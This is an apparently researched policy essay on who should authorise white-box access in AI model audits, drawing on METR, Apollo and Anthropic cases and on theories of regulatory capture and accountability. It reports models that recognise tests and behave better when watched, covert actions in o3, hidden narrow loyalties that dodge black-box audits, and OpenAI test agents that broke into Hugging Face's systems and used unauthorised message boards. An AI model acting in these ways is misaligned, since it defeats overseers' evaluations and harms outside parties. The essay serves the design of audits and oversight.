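# Who should authorise escalation to white-box access in AI model audits

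## What white-box access is, and what is decided when an audit escalates

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI model, and often of the company behind it, to find out whether it meets some standard, such as treating two groups of job applicants alike or refusing to help anyone build a weapon. A handful of companies own the most capable models and keep their inner workings secret, so outside auditors see only what they are allowed to see. Most audits begin with the auditor sending the model questions and studying the answers. Occasionally the answers raise a suspicion that further questions cannot settle, and the auditor asks to look inside the model. Today the developer nearly always decides whether to allow this, although EU law lets the European Commission demand access. The decision could instead belong to the auditor, an independent arbiter or panel, something like a court,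 or, if states come to govern AI by treaty, the executive council of a treaty organisation.

Looking inside a language model means examining its weights and activations. The model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer sets by training. When a user sends a text, the computer passes it through dozens of layers of arithmetic that use the weights, and each layer produces intermediate numbers called activations. After the last layer, the computer calculates a score for every possible next word, turns the scores into probabilities and picks a word. Activations record what happened in a single run, whereas anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model themselves.

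### Four kinds of access

Later writers on audits have mostly kept the terms used in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some information, such as the probabilities behind each word or the model's raw reasoning before it answers. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the weights, architecture and activations, and retrain the model to see what behaviour surfaces. Outside-the-box access, which is separate from these three levels, covers how the developer made the model, including training data, code, documentation and the results of internal tests.

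In one of their examples, an auditor worries that a model panders to its users' politics. From outside, the auditor can pose as a conservative, then as a liberal, and compare the replies. If a hundred pairs of replies match, that shows only that the model didn't pander in those hundred cases. With output probabilities, the auditor might also notice the model leaning further towards one answer for one user, even where the printed reply stays the same. With activations, the auditor can run a better test by training a simple classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's internal state. If the classifier fails, the model is apparently not tracking the user's politics, which it would need to do in order to pander. That is stronger evidence than matching replies. An auditor with outside-the-box access can also find out who produced the training data, since an unrepresentative group would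 suggest where to look for bias.

The boundaries between black-box, grey-box and white-box access are not settled. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts raw reasoning text as black-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for an investigator who has deployment logs and system prompts but no model internals. A rule that lets an auditor move "from grey-box to white-box" would therefore mean different things to different readers, and its drafters would do better to list the specific items the auditor may access.

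Charnock and colleagues come close to such a list. Their three Access Levels, meant for tests of dangerous capabilities, combine access to the model with information and time, which auditors also need. Each level includes what the level below it allows.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Where it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, reasoning text, versions without safety training, safety filters on or off | Minimal, such as the system prompt and training topics | At least 20 business days | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
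| AL2 | Word probabilities, control over sampling, retraining on the auditor's own data | Substantial, such as how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 business days | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | Full activations and gradients (how outputs respond to small internal changes), retraining towards the auditor's own objective | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | A release decision that hangs on the results, or a case where privacy-preserving tools work reliably |

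The levels are an attempt to define "appropriate" access, which the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks developers to give outside evaluators but does not define. Charnock and colleagues regard AL1 as current best practice, AL2 as the state of the art and AL3 as beyond the state of the art. In January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Outside evaluators also had only about a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

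Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, grade how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. Their four AI Assurance Levels cover the whole company as well as its models, and include white-box access only from the third level, a level they judged not yet feasible.

### Why an auditor would ask for more

The most pressing reason is that models have begun to recognise tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a policy paper from an organisation that tests models for deception, calls this evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested, a clean result is weak evidence of how it will behave in use. This awareness is easy to catch when the model writes in its reasoning that the scenario looks artificial, but sometimes the model writes nothing about it. Anthropic's researchers looked for such unverbalised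 awareness in Claude Mythos Preview, using probes on the activations and a tool that translates activations into sentences. They found unverbalised awareness 6.5% of the time and verbalised awareness 0.8% of the time. By those figures, an auditor who could read only the model's text would have missed roughly eight cases in nine. A second Anthropic method, also cited by Apollo, showed signs of awareness 16% of the time where the model had not expressed any in writing.

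A model's awareness of being tested matters because it affects behaviour. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the reasoning of OpenAI's model o3. Removing passages about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

Apollo conducts evaluations for the large developers and has an obvious interest in better access, so its case deserves scrutiny. The o3 experiment required editing the model's reasoning text but not viewing its activations, so it supports going beyond black-box access without showing that auditors need full access to the model's internals. Anthropic's own system card for Mythos Preview (April 2026) also gives a more qualified account than Apollo's summary. In automated audits, 7.6% of the model's turns showed some form of test awareness, and another 9.4% were too ambiguous to classify.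 When the researchers suppressed the internal signs of test awareness in an early version of the model, misbehaviour rose modestly, mostly through cooperation with human misuse, while the effects on deception and power-seeking were small. The hidden awareness is therefore real, but how much it distorts audits probably varies by model and behaviour.

Another reason to escalate is the size of the search. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) concerns models with a hidden loyalty to a person or organisation that shows only under narrow conditions. An auditor with black-box access can in principle try every pairing of a condition with a possible beneficiary. With 50 conditions and 100 beneficiaries, there are 5,000 pairings. At 20 trial conversations per pairing, the paper's example of a workable budget, testing them all would take 100,000 conversations. The auditor must also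 have thought of the right condition. White-box methods might do better. The paper did not try them, but it cites earlier work in which simple probes on activations detected similar hidden triggers.

None of this means that every audit needs access to the model's internals. The best evidence comes from *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), which simulated audits with a small neural network, the probe, acting as the auditor. The paper varied what the probe could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was, and ran each combination 64 times, on three tasks.

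The fairness task involved training 1,650 small classifiers and using the probe to estimate how far each one's average predictions differed between two groups. Deeper access cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was reasonably large. That makes sense because the fairness gap is calculated from the classifier's outputs, which are available without deeper access.

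The second task was to catch a developer who cheats by answering a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. Goyal and colleagues measured success on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect sorting. With outputs alone, the probe stayed at about 0.50 regardless of its size or how many queries it made. On average, access to the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. The probe therefore needed access beyond outputs to do better than guessing, but adding all these average gains to the 0.50 baseline gives only about 0.7.

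The last task was lie detection in four open-weight language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to one hidden layer raised the score by 0.13 on the same scale, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With one layer and 100 transcripts, the probe scored 0.92, slightly better than its 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no layers. When the researchers tested the probes on kinds of lie that were not in the training data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind of lie, more access made the results worse, perhaps because the probe had overfitted to the lies in its training data.

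These are simulations, two of them on toy classifiers with five input features, and Goyal and colleagues do not present the curves as representative of audits in general. More access here means seeing more layers, and they did not test what an auditor gains from the weights or the training data. But the pattern is hard to reconcile with a rule that more access is always better. A fairness auditor who asks for activations should probably get a larger query budget instead. An auditor looking for lies may need only one layer, not the whole model. If the fairness auditor comes to suspect that the developer is faking the answers, the audit becomes the second task, where outputs are worthless. Somebody has to judge which of these situations an audit is in.

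### Trigger, authorisation and scope

The word "escalation" tends to cover three separate decisions, which different people could make. The first is whether a trigger has occurred, meaning a finding or event that gives a reason to ask for deeper access. The second is whether to authorise that access. The third is its scope: which parts of the model the auditor can access, for how long, and under what conditions. For example, an auditor might report that a model's reasoning keeps mentioning tests (the trigger). A panel might agree that this justifies examining the activations (the authorisation), then limit the auditor to two layers, for three weeks, on the developer's premises, with no copying (the scope).

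These are easy to conflate. Apollo Research proposes that evaluators should get access to a model's activations by default wherever they can reasonably suspect that it is aware of being evaluated or is deliberately underperforming. Under that rule, a finding that the trigger is met also settles whether access is authorised. But Apollo also advises evaluators to assume that awareness is always present, so the trigger is always met and the rule amounts to standing access. That may be the right policy for tests of deception, but it should be adopted openly rather than through the definition of a trigger.

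The scope of access can be as contentious as the authorisation itself, and more technical. Casper and colleagues say that sharing a small subset of the weights is unlikely to endanger a model, whereas sharing the products of weights and activations may let someone reconstruct the weights. A developer can therefore have good reason to object to one request but not to another that looks similar. Casper and colleagues concluded that developers need a way to raise such objections and have someone adjudicate them. Brundage and colleagues want the access agreement to state in advance when access may be "expanded, restricted, or revoked", with quick, independent mediation of disputes so that they do not delay the audit.

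Authorising escalation means making the second decision, and also the third if the same body sets the terms. The auditor can usually decide the trigger, since the auditor is the one examining the evidence.

### What a wrong decision costs

Wrongly refusing white-box access can leave a dangerous model unexamined. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game in which a team with the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective and a team limited to queries did not. Had the second team been real auditors who were refused access, they would have had no hidden objective to report. Delay can do the same damage, because access granted after release comes too late to inform the release decision.

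Wrongly granting white-box access can expose a model's weights, which nobody can recall once someone has copied them. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence institute RUSI with Google's support, lists the ways this might happen, from theft to access that stays open after the audit has ended. In its clearest example, which was accidental, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the full model, including the weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

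Meta, however, had handed out the file, which a white-box audit need not do. Auditors can instead run whatever analyses they like on the developer's servers without ever holding the weights, an arrangement Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes a design for this that uses secure hardware and a controlled channel for releasing results. Some risk remains, because activations and gradients can help a determined person reverse-engineer a model. Still, the harm from a wrong grant depends heavily on its terms, so a body that can set conditions has a much better choice than one that can only approve or refuse.

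The two errors also differ in how likely they are to be discovered. A leak of weights tends to become public, and people will ask who let the auditor in, whereas a wrong refusal may never be discovered because nobody looked. As a partial remedy, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification. This gives developers a reason not to refuse, but it has less effect on a cautious arbiter or official, who can expect blame for a leak but not for a missed danger, and so will be tempted to refuse too often.

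## The present default: the developer decides

Auditors today usually get access to an AI developer by agreement with it. The agreement sets out what the auditor may examine, where and for how long, and what the auditor may publish afterwards. If the auditor wants something the agreement doesn't cover, the auditor has to ask, and the developer can refuse. Hardly anyone except the European Commission can do much about a refusal.

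Developers do often agree. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an assessment of the risks from AI agents that these companies use internally. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour. The cases that matter for escalation are those in which the auditor needs more than the developer first offered, and the best-documented example comes from the summer of 2026.

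### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Goyal and colleagues note that the breach did not trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. The law requires reports only of "critical safety incidents", a term it ties to death, injury and catastrophic risk from what a model does outside an evaluation. OpenAI invited outsiders in anyway. It reached an agreement with METR on 29 July, and that evening two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, started work at OpenAI's offices on the only external investigation.

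METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, describes the terms. The investigators could address seven questions:

- which models took part
- what instructions the agents had
- what they did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they hid their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the benchmark they were attempting had contributed

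The first six questions resembled ones that METR had proposed in July for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the last. The agreement left out METR's proposed questions about whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes.

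OpenAI also set the dates in scope, from 26 June to 13 July. It said that a model had first gained administrator access to an internal software repository on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. METR's analysis supported the end date, but checking the start date was out of scope. The investigators could say a good deal about what happened inside the window, but very little about whether it was the right one. OpenAI had already said publicly that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and that they went on compromising its own infrastructure after 13 July, but the investigators could not look into either.

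The original plan was for two days on the premises. OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts of agent runs, which it had selected, and about 150,000 entries from the agents' message board. The investigators asked for more and got about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, all 1.2 million message board entries. They wrote in their draft report that they could not draw confident conclusions. OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August. Before that visit, METR sent an optional proposal for much broader data, but OpenAI chose to keep using the existing set because assembling the rest would take substantial time.

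During the second visit, the investigators learned how much of the relevant activity was missing from their transcripts. They took the 15 messages about the attack from a random sample and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They found three, and OpenAI found six after a more careful search. OpenAI then repeated the exercise on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It invited the investigators back for 15 and 16 August and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time OpenAI had selected the transcripts with a simple search whose workings METR could see. This brought the total to roughly 1,300, and METR estimated that the agents in them accounted for well over 95% of the relevant message board activity.

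The consent model eventually worked here because OpenAI agreed three times. If OpenAI had stopped after the second visit, METR could only have published findings based on about a third of the evidence, with a warning to that effect.

The investigators still could not query the internal research model that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators had the model's raw reasoning from more than a thousand runs, so they could read what the agents had planned. But without even black-box access, they could not put the model in a new situation to see whether it would do something worse, which was one of the questions the agreement excluded. The final analysis relied on transcripts and messages, with nothing from the model's internals, so the case is only indirect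 evidence about white-box access, though it is much better evidence of how access widens when the developer decides.

OpenAI also controlled publication. METR was free to describe the scope and terms in outline, and OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, citing intellectual property, and METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. METR says that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

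Despite these limits, OpenAI gave METR a lot of help. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the data, which it valued at about $400,000. At METR's request, OpenAI raised its processing limit from 40 million tokens (word fragments) a minute to 400 million. OpenAI also turned off safety filters that had interfered with the work, and nine of its researchers answered questions in some depth during a busy period. METR called the exercise "an excellent precedent" for outside investigations of such incidents.

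That praise should be read alongside a footnote in which METR writes that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that it was aware it might give developers a reason not to bring in outsiders after future incidents. METR says these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, although it stands by its substantive claims. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but readers can't tell which sentences would have been more critical if it had been sure of future access. Refusing payment doesn't solve this problem, because METR still stood to lose access.

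### Five months to reach Mythos

The EU was slower to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, said the model could outperform most people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and restricted access to organisations it had vetted. The European Commission wanted ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to have access. The Next Web counted four or five meetings between the Commission and Anthropic, with little progress. In May, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*, 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission calling for access. Anthropic declined a parliamentary committee's invitation to a hearing, citing short notice. Commission officials then flew to San Francisco, and at the start of June news came that Anthropic had agreed to give ENISA access.

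ENISA still couldn't use the model. The EU first had to set up a mechanism with suitable security safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Then the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the order shut ENISA out while some early testers, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept a preview version. Washington lifted the restrictions on 30 June, but the Commission did not confirm that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 until 10 September, five months after the announcement. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* attributes the wait to the export order and to months of wrangling over the nature and scope of access. ENISA may use the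 model only for defensive purposes and does not have the newer version, Mythos 5.1.

ENISA waited five months to run a model with dangerous hacking capabilities, even though nobody was asking for the weights. This was not an ordinary audit, and a careful company might reasonably take its time over such a request. The Commission's powers to compel access came into force on 2 August, about five weeks before ENISA gained access, and the Commission has not said whether they were the reason.

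OpenAI gave ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of releasing it on 3 September. Anthropic has never made Mythos 5 generally available, and OpenAI had no export order to wait out, so the comparison doesn't necessarily show that OpenAI was more willing to give access.

### What the developer lets the public read

A developer can also show an auditor a great deal while limiting what everyone else learns. In August 2026 Anthropic completed a *Risk Report* (2026) on the dangers its models posed. It published a redacted version and gave METR the internal one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the internal version. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But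 they also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. To its credit, it did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. But the public learned of the discrepancy only because Anthropic chose not to use its veto.

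METR's next work at Anthropic had different terms. In October, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026), the company gave METR researchers employee-level access to internal systems. On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether any findings depended on it. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, including an unwelcome one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but called it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. However, Anthropic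 redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

Anthropic held a veto over the lighter review, yet that review was published in full, while the deeper one was published without most of its best evidence. This makes sense because a risk report contains arguments the company has already decided to make, whereas an auditor with free access to internal systems will come across trade secrets. White-box audits will probably resemble the deeper review, so a rule that settles only who grants access would still let the developer decide how much of the evidence others can check.

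### Is developer consent good enough?

Security is the obvious argument for leaving the decision with the developer. The developer knows how its systems could leak, and it loses most directly if a competitor gets the weights. Goyal and colleagues add that companies also worry about trade secrets and personal data, and that outsiders can use even ordinary query access to imitate a model or extract its training data. The cases partly support this argument. OpenAI had a plausible reason to lock away a model that had just taken part in an attack, and the EU needed a secure setup before it could run Mythos. But no independent party could test whether OpenAI might have allowed supervised queries on its own premises. And the stated reasons for cutting the published reports were intellectual property and competition, which have little to do with protecting weights. A developer's knowledge of its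 own security is a good reason to hear its objections and let it propose conditions, but not to let it rule on them.

Speed is a better argument for letting the developer decide than critics tend to allow. METR was at work in OpenAI's offices sixteen days after the last attack on Hugging Face, and it published four weeks later. METR sent a revised data request on 13 August, and OpenAI agreed to most of it the next day. A tribunal seems unlikely to match that. But the speed depends entirely on the developer's goodwill, as the EU discovered, and some of it came from sacrificing completeness, since OpenAI initially chose the smaller dataset to save time.

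Consent also needs no new law, so it can work now in any country whose government doesn't interfere. In the Mythos case, Anthropic had already agreed when the US government stepped in, so a developer's consent may not be enough even where no law requires anything more. Without a law requiring access, a developer can also refuse without breaking any rule. Brundage and colleagues suggest drawing an adverse inference from an unjustified refusal, but this would require the auditor to publicly criticise the company whose next invitation it needs.

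The argument I find hardest to dismiss would be about candour, and it deserves weight whoever makes it.

A company that takes part willingly gives auditors help as well as files. OpenAI's researchers explained how they had built the datasets, and one of them helped METR examine 18.8 million repository entries that its own dataset did not include. Anthropic also benefited from taking part. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems, and found three. While assembling transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a fourth case in a set that the scan had missed. A company under compulsion might hand over only what the order listed.

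Voluntary cooperation works best when the company expects the audit to go reasonably well, or at least to leave it no worse off than refusing would, but an auditor most needs white-box access when the evidence points to something the company doesn't want found. These cases don't show what happens then, because the developer eventually agreed in all of them. When a developer turns an auditor away at the start, there is usually no report.

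## Speed, capture, political blocking and accountability defined

Taking the decision away from the developer helps only if the new authoriser decides better. It could give the auditor access sooner, have less reason to favour the developer, be harder for a government to stop, or have to answer for its mistakes. An institution with one of these qualities may lack the others.

Speed is the time between the auditor's request and usable access. It includes the authoriser's deliberation, any appeal that holds up access, and the developer's compliance. Compliance can take the longest. ENISA waited roughly three months after Anthropic had agreed to give it access to Mythos, so measuring only up to the agreement would have missed most of the delay. METR started work at OpenAI on the day the two agreed, but didn't receive the transcripts covering nearly all the relevant activity until about seventeen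 days later. If the auditor can start work while an appeal is pending, the appeal adds no delay, but it may come too late to prevent a leak.

Comparisons of average time to access can make developer consent look faster than it is, because they leave out requests that developers refuse. However, careful procedure does add delay and expense. *The theory of economic regulation* (Stigler, 1971) cites a finding that gas sold across American state lines cost 5 to 6 percent more than gas sold within a state because federal reviews were slow and expensive.

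### Capture works through incentives

Stigler's larger claim was that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". One of his examples is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines. The board allowed no new trunk airline to start up between its creation in 1938 and Stigler's article in 1971. This was capture without political blocking, because the board was free to admit new airlines but, on Stigler's account, used its power to protect the existing ones.

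Laffont and Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988, published in 1991) models how an industry might win over its supervisor. The model has a regulated firm, an agency that supervises it, and Congress, which sets the rules but depends on the agency for information. The firm knows whether its costs are low or high. The agency sometimes finds proof of the true costs and sometimes finds nothing. It can't forge proof, but it can hide proof by reporting that it found nothing, and Congress can't tell the difference. A low-cost firm earns more when Congress doesn't know its costs, so it has a reason to reward the agency for hiding proof.

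The reward for a regulator's leniency is seldom a bribe. Laffont and Tirole list the hope of a later job with the firm, personal friendships, campaign money for politicians with influence over the agency, and freedom from public criticism by the industry. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, argue that a firm may even prefer promising a job to making a secret payment. Everyone can see whom the firm hires, so lenient regulators have good reason to believe the promise.

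Anyone who authorises white-box access would be in much the same position as the agency. The authoriser would read the auditor's confidential evidence and hear the developer's confidential objections. If the authoriser then announced that the case for access was too weak, hardly anyone else could check. In the model, Congress responds by reducing what the firm stands to gain or lose from the agency's report, so the firm has less to gain from influencing the agency. This is another argument for supervised access on the developer's own servers, because a developer that risks less when access is granted has less reason to cultivate the authoriser. But the developer may also fear what the auditor will find, and no security measure reduces that fear.

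Groups other than developers can capture an authoriser. Laffont and Tirole's model includes capture by organised consumers, such as environmentalists. An authoriser might also serve a rival developer, a government that wants a foreign company's secrets, or the auditors themselves, who get more work each time access is granted. Capture can therefore lead to too much access as well as too little.

It is also easy to see capture where there isn't any. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define it as regulation that an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly directs away from the public interest and towards its own. A decision that merely happens to suit the industry doesn't qualify. Even the Civil Aeronautics Board, which they consider the closest American case, leaves room for doubt. METR has admitted that its relationships with developers affected some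 judgment calls, but that wouldn't qualify either without evidence that a developer had set out to produce that effect. Nor would an official refusing access purely for fear of a leak. Although this strict standard suits a historian making an accusation, someone designing an authoriser can reasonably act on a bad incentive before anyone has exploited it, so the test here is how strong the incentive is.

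Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off abolishing or replacing the regulation, from weak capture, where the regulation still does some good. The distinction is useful because the alternative to a flawed arbiter is often to let the developer decide, and an arbiter with a mild bias towards developers could still be an improvement on that.

### Blocking works through the power to say no

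Political blocking can occur whenever someone other than the authoriser can stop the decision, even if the authoriser is unbiased. In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, Tsebelis (1995) calls any person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo a veto player. He was writing about legislation, but the same logic applies to a decision on access. In *Veto Players* (2002), he uses "winset" for the set of outcomes that every veto player would accept in place of the status quo. Change gets harder as the veto players become more numerous, further apart in what they want, and more united internally.

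Suppose three bodies must agree before an auditor gets any white-box access. One wants the auditor to have six weeks but would settle for less, another would accept up to three weeks, and the last would accept up to one. The most that can pass is one week. If a fourth body that opposes all access must also agree, nothing can pass, however strong the evidence. With only the first three bodies, much depends on who drafts the terms. Tsebelis calls an actor who makes take-it-or-leave-it proposals an agenda setter, and in this example that actor could choose anything from a few hours to a week.

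In a footnote, Tsebelis says that the proper comparison is with the default outcome, which is usually but not necessarily the status quo. If the auditor gets six weeks by default, and all four bodies must agree to shorten it, the body that wants six weeks can protect the auditor's time by withholding its agreement. The fourth body's opposition alone then has no effect. A treaty council's voting rule can reverse the default in this way.

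The Congressional Research Service, in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), describes how blocking can happen without capture. Some American commissions, including the National Transportation Safety Board, can't act without a quorum. The Senate could refuse to confirm new members until too few remained to form one. The remaining members might be honest, expert and convinced that an investigation should go ahead, but unable to order it.

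A veto is political blocking only if the reasons for it are unrelated to the evidence. A government that stops an audit because the auditor's computers are insecure is judging the risk of access, and it may be right, but a government with other motives can give the same reason. The American export order that shut ENISA out of Mythos was a veto because it overrode access that Anthropic had agreed to give. Whether it was also political blocking depends on what the US government was trying to achieve.

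Capture and political blocking work differently, so they need different remedies. Secure pay and limits on later employment make an authoriser harder to capture, but they don't help when the Senate won't confirm anyone. Removing a veto or changing the default addresses that blocking but doesn't change the authoriser's incentives. A developer can also use both routes at once by lobbying a politician who holds a veto.

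### Accountability and independence

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office or a professional body. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. These range from criminal penalties to bad publicity, and they need not come from the forum itself. An ombudsman, for example, often has no power to punish anyone but can prompt a parliament to act. An authoriser that is accountable in this sense should have to explain its decisions to refuse white-box access as well as its decisions to grant it.

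Under this definition, publishing the reasons for a decision isn't enough for accountability, because publication doesn't guarantee that any particular forum will examine them. Consulting people beforehand isn't enough either, because accountability comes after the decision. A developer that refuses an auditor is barely accountable by this test, since hardly any forum can make it explain why.

An authoriser with several members raises what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, in which outsiders can't work out who was responsible for what. He thinks holding every member responsible for what the whole group does can work for a small body that decides collectively, but is often unfair in a large organisation. Public bodies also face a problem of many eyes, because they answer to several forums with different standards. A legislature might ask an authoriser about the dangers it missed, while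 a security agency might ask only about leaks.

More accountability can lead to worse decisions. In *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), Maskin and Tirole model an official who knows which of two actions is right, while the public can only guess. An official who faces re-election and badly wants to keep the job picks the action the public expects to be right, even when it is wrong. An official who can't be voted out, called a "judge" in the model, has no reason to pander but may have the wrong aims, and the public can't remove a judge whose aims are wrong.

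Maskin and Tirole conclude that judges should take highly technical decisions, because the public's guess on such matters is poor and an elected official is less likely to do the work of finding the right answer. Access to a model's internals is about as technical as public decisions get, so the argument favours an independent authoriser. The argument is weaker if the public is likely enough to learn before the election whether the decision was right, since in their model even officials who are desperate to stay in office then choose correctly. With white-box access, though, the public tends to find out about leaks but not about wrong refusals. Maskin and Tirole don't model feedback this lopsided, but it would presumably push an elected authoriser towards refusing.

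American law has recently moved away from independent regulators. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), decided on 29 June, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a rule that let the president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The majority held that officers who exercise the president's power are accountable to him only if he can dismiss them at will. It also quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning about the problem of many hands, that sharing executive power among several people "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility".

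According to the Congressional Research Service, the president can now probably fire the members of dozens of similar commissions at will, although the Court upheld protection from removal for the governors of the Federal Reserve on the same day. The Court treats carrying out a congressional mandate against private parties as executive power. The ruling would therefore probably cover a federal commission that could order a company to open its model to auditors, and its members could be fired for granting access that the president opposed.

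Under Bovens's definition, much of this is control rather than accountability. The president told the two commissioners he dismissed that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not allege any failing that they could have disputed. An authoriser could instead be required to defend its decisions afterwards to a court or legislative committee, and be dismissed only for neglect or bad faith. That would reduce the conflict between accountability and independence but not remove it, because consequences severe enough to discipline a bad authoriser may also frighten a good one.

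### Same evidence, different answer

Several possible authorisers may receive the same evidence from an auditor, agree on what it shows, and still decide differently. A simple calculation with illustrative numbers can show this.

Let *p* be the probability that white-box access reveals a serious hidden problem, *L* the loss that discovering it would avert, and *D* the expected loss from disclosure, mainly through leaked weights or trade secrets. The expected benefit of access is *p* × *L*, while *D* applies whether or not the auditor finds anything. Access is therefore worth granting when *p* × *L* is greater than *D*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *D*/*L*. If *L* is 100 and *D* is 10, the threshold for *p* is 10%.

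Real authorisers won't feel the whole of either amount. An auditor doesn't own the weights and might feel only a fifth of *D*, or 2, which lowers the threshold to 2%. An official who fears blame for a leak might count only a quarter of *L*, or 25, which raises the threshold to 40%. Even if both read the evidence correctly, the official would wrongly refuse access when *p* is 20%, and the auditor would wrongly go ahead when *p* is 5%.

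The authoriser's threshold depends on the ratio between the shares of *D* and *L* they feel. Someone who feels a fifth of each has a threshold of 10%, the same as someone who feels both in full. An authoriser therefore needs a balanced stake in the outcome rather than a large one, although someone with almost nothing at stake may not work hard at estimating *p*. Capture upsets the balance, and an auditor's payment terms can too. Accountability can restore it if the forum asks about refusals as well as leaks, or make the imbalance worse if the forum asks only about leaks. Blocking is a different problem, because an authoriser with exactly the right threshold may still not have the final say. Anyone with a veto must also be satisfied, and if their motives have nothing to do with the evidence, no value of *p* will be high enough.

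Delay raises the threshold for everyone. Suppose there is a 5% chance each day of losing the evidence, perhaps because the developer updates the model or deletes its logs. The chance that the evidence survives for 30 days is 0.95^30, or about 21%. The expected benefit falls to about 21% of its original value while *D* stays at 10, so the threshold rises from 10% to about 47%. A case with a *p* of 20% justifies access on the day of the request but not two weeks later. After 45 days, the expected benefit of access is less than *D* even if the problem is certain to exist.

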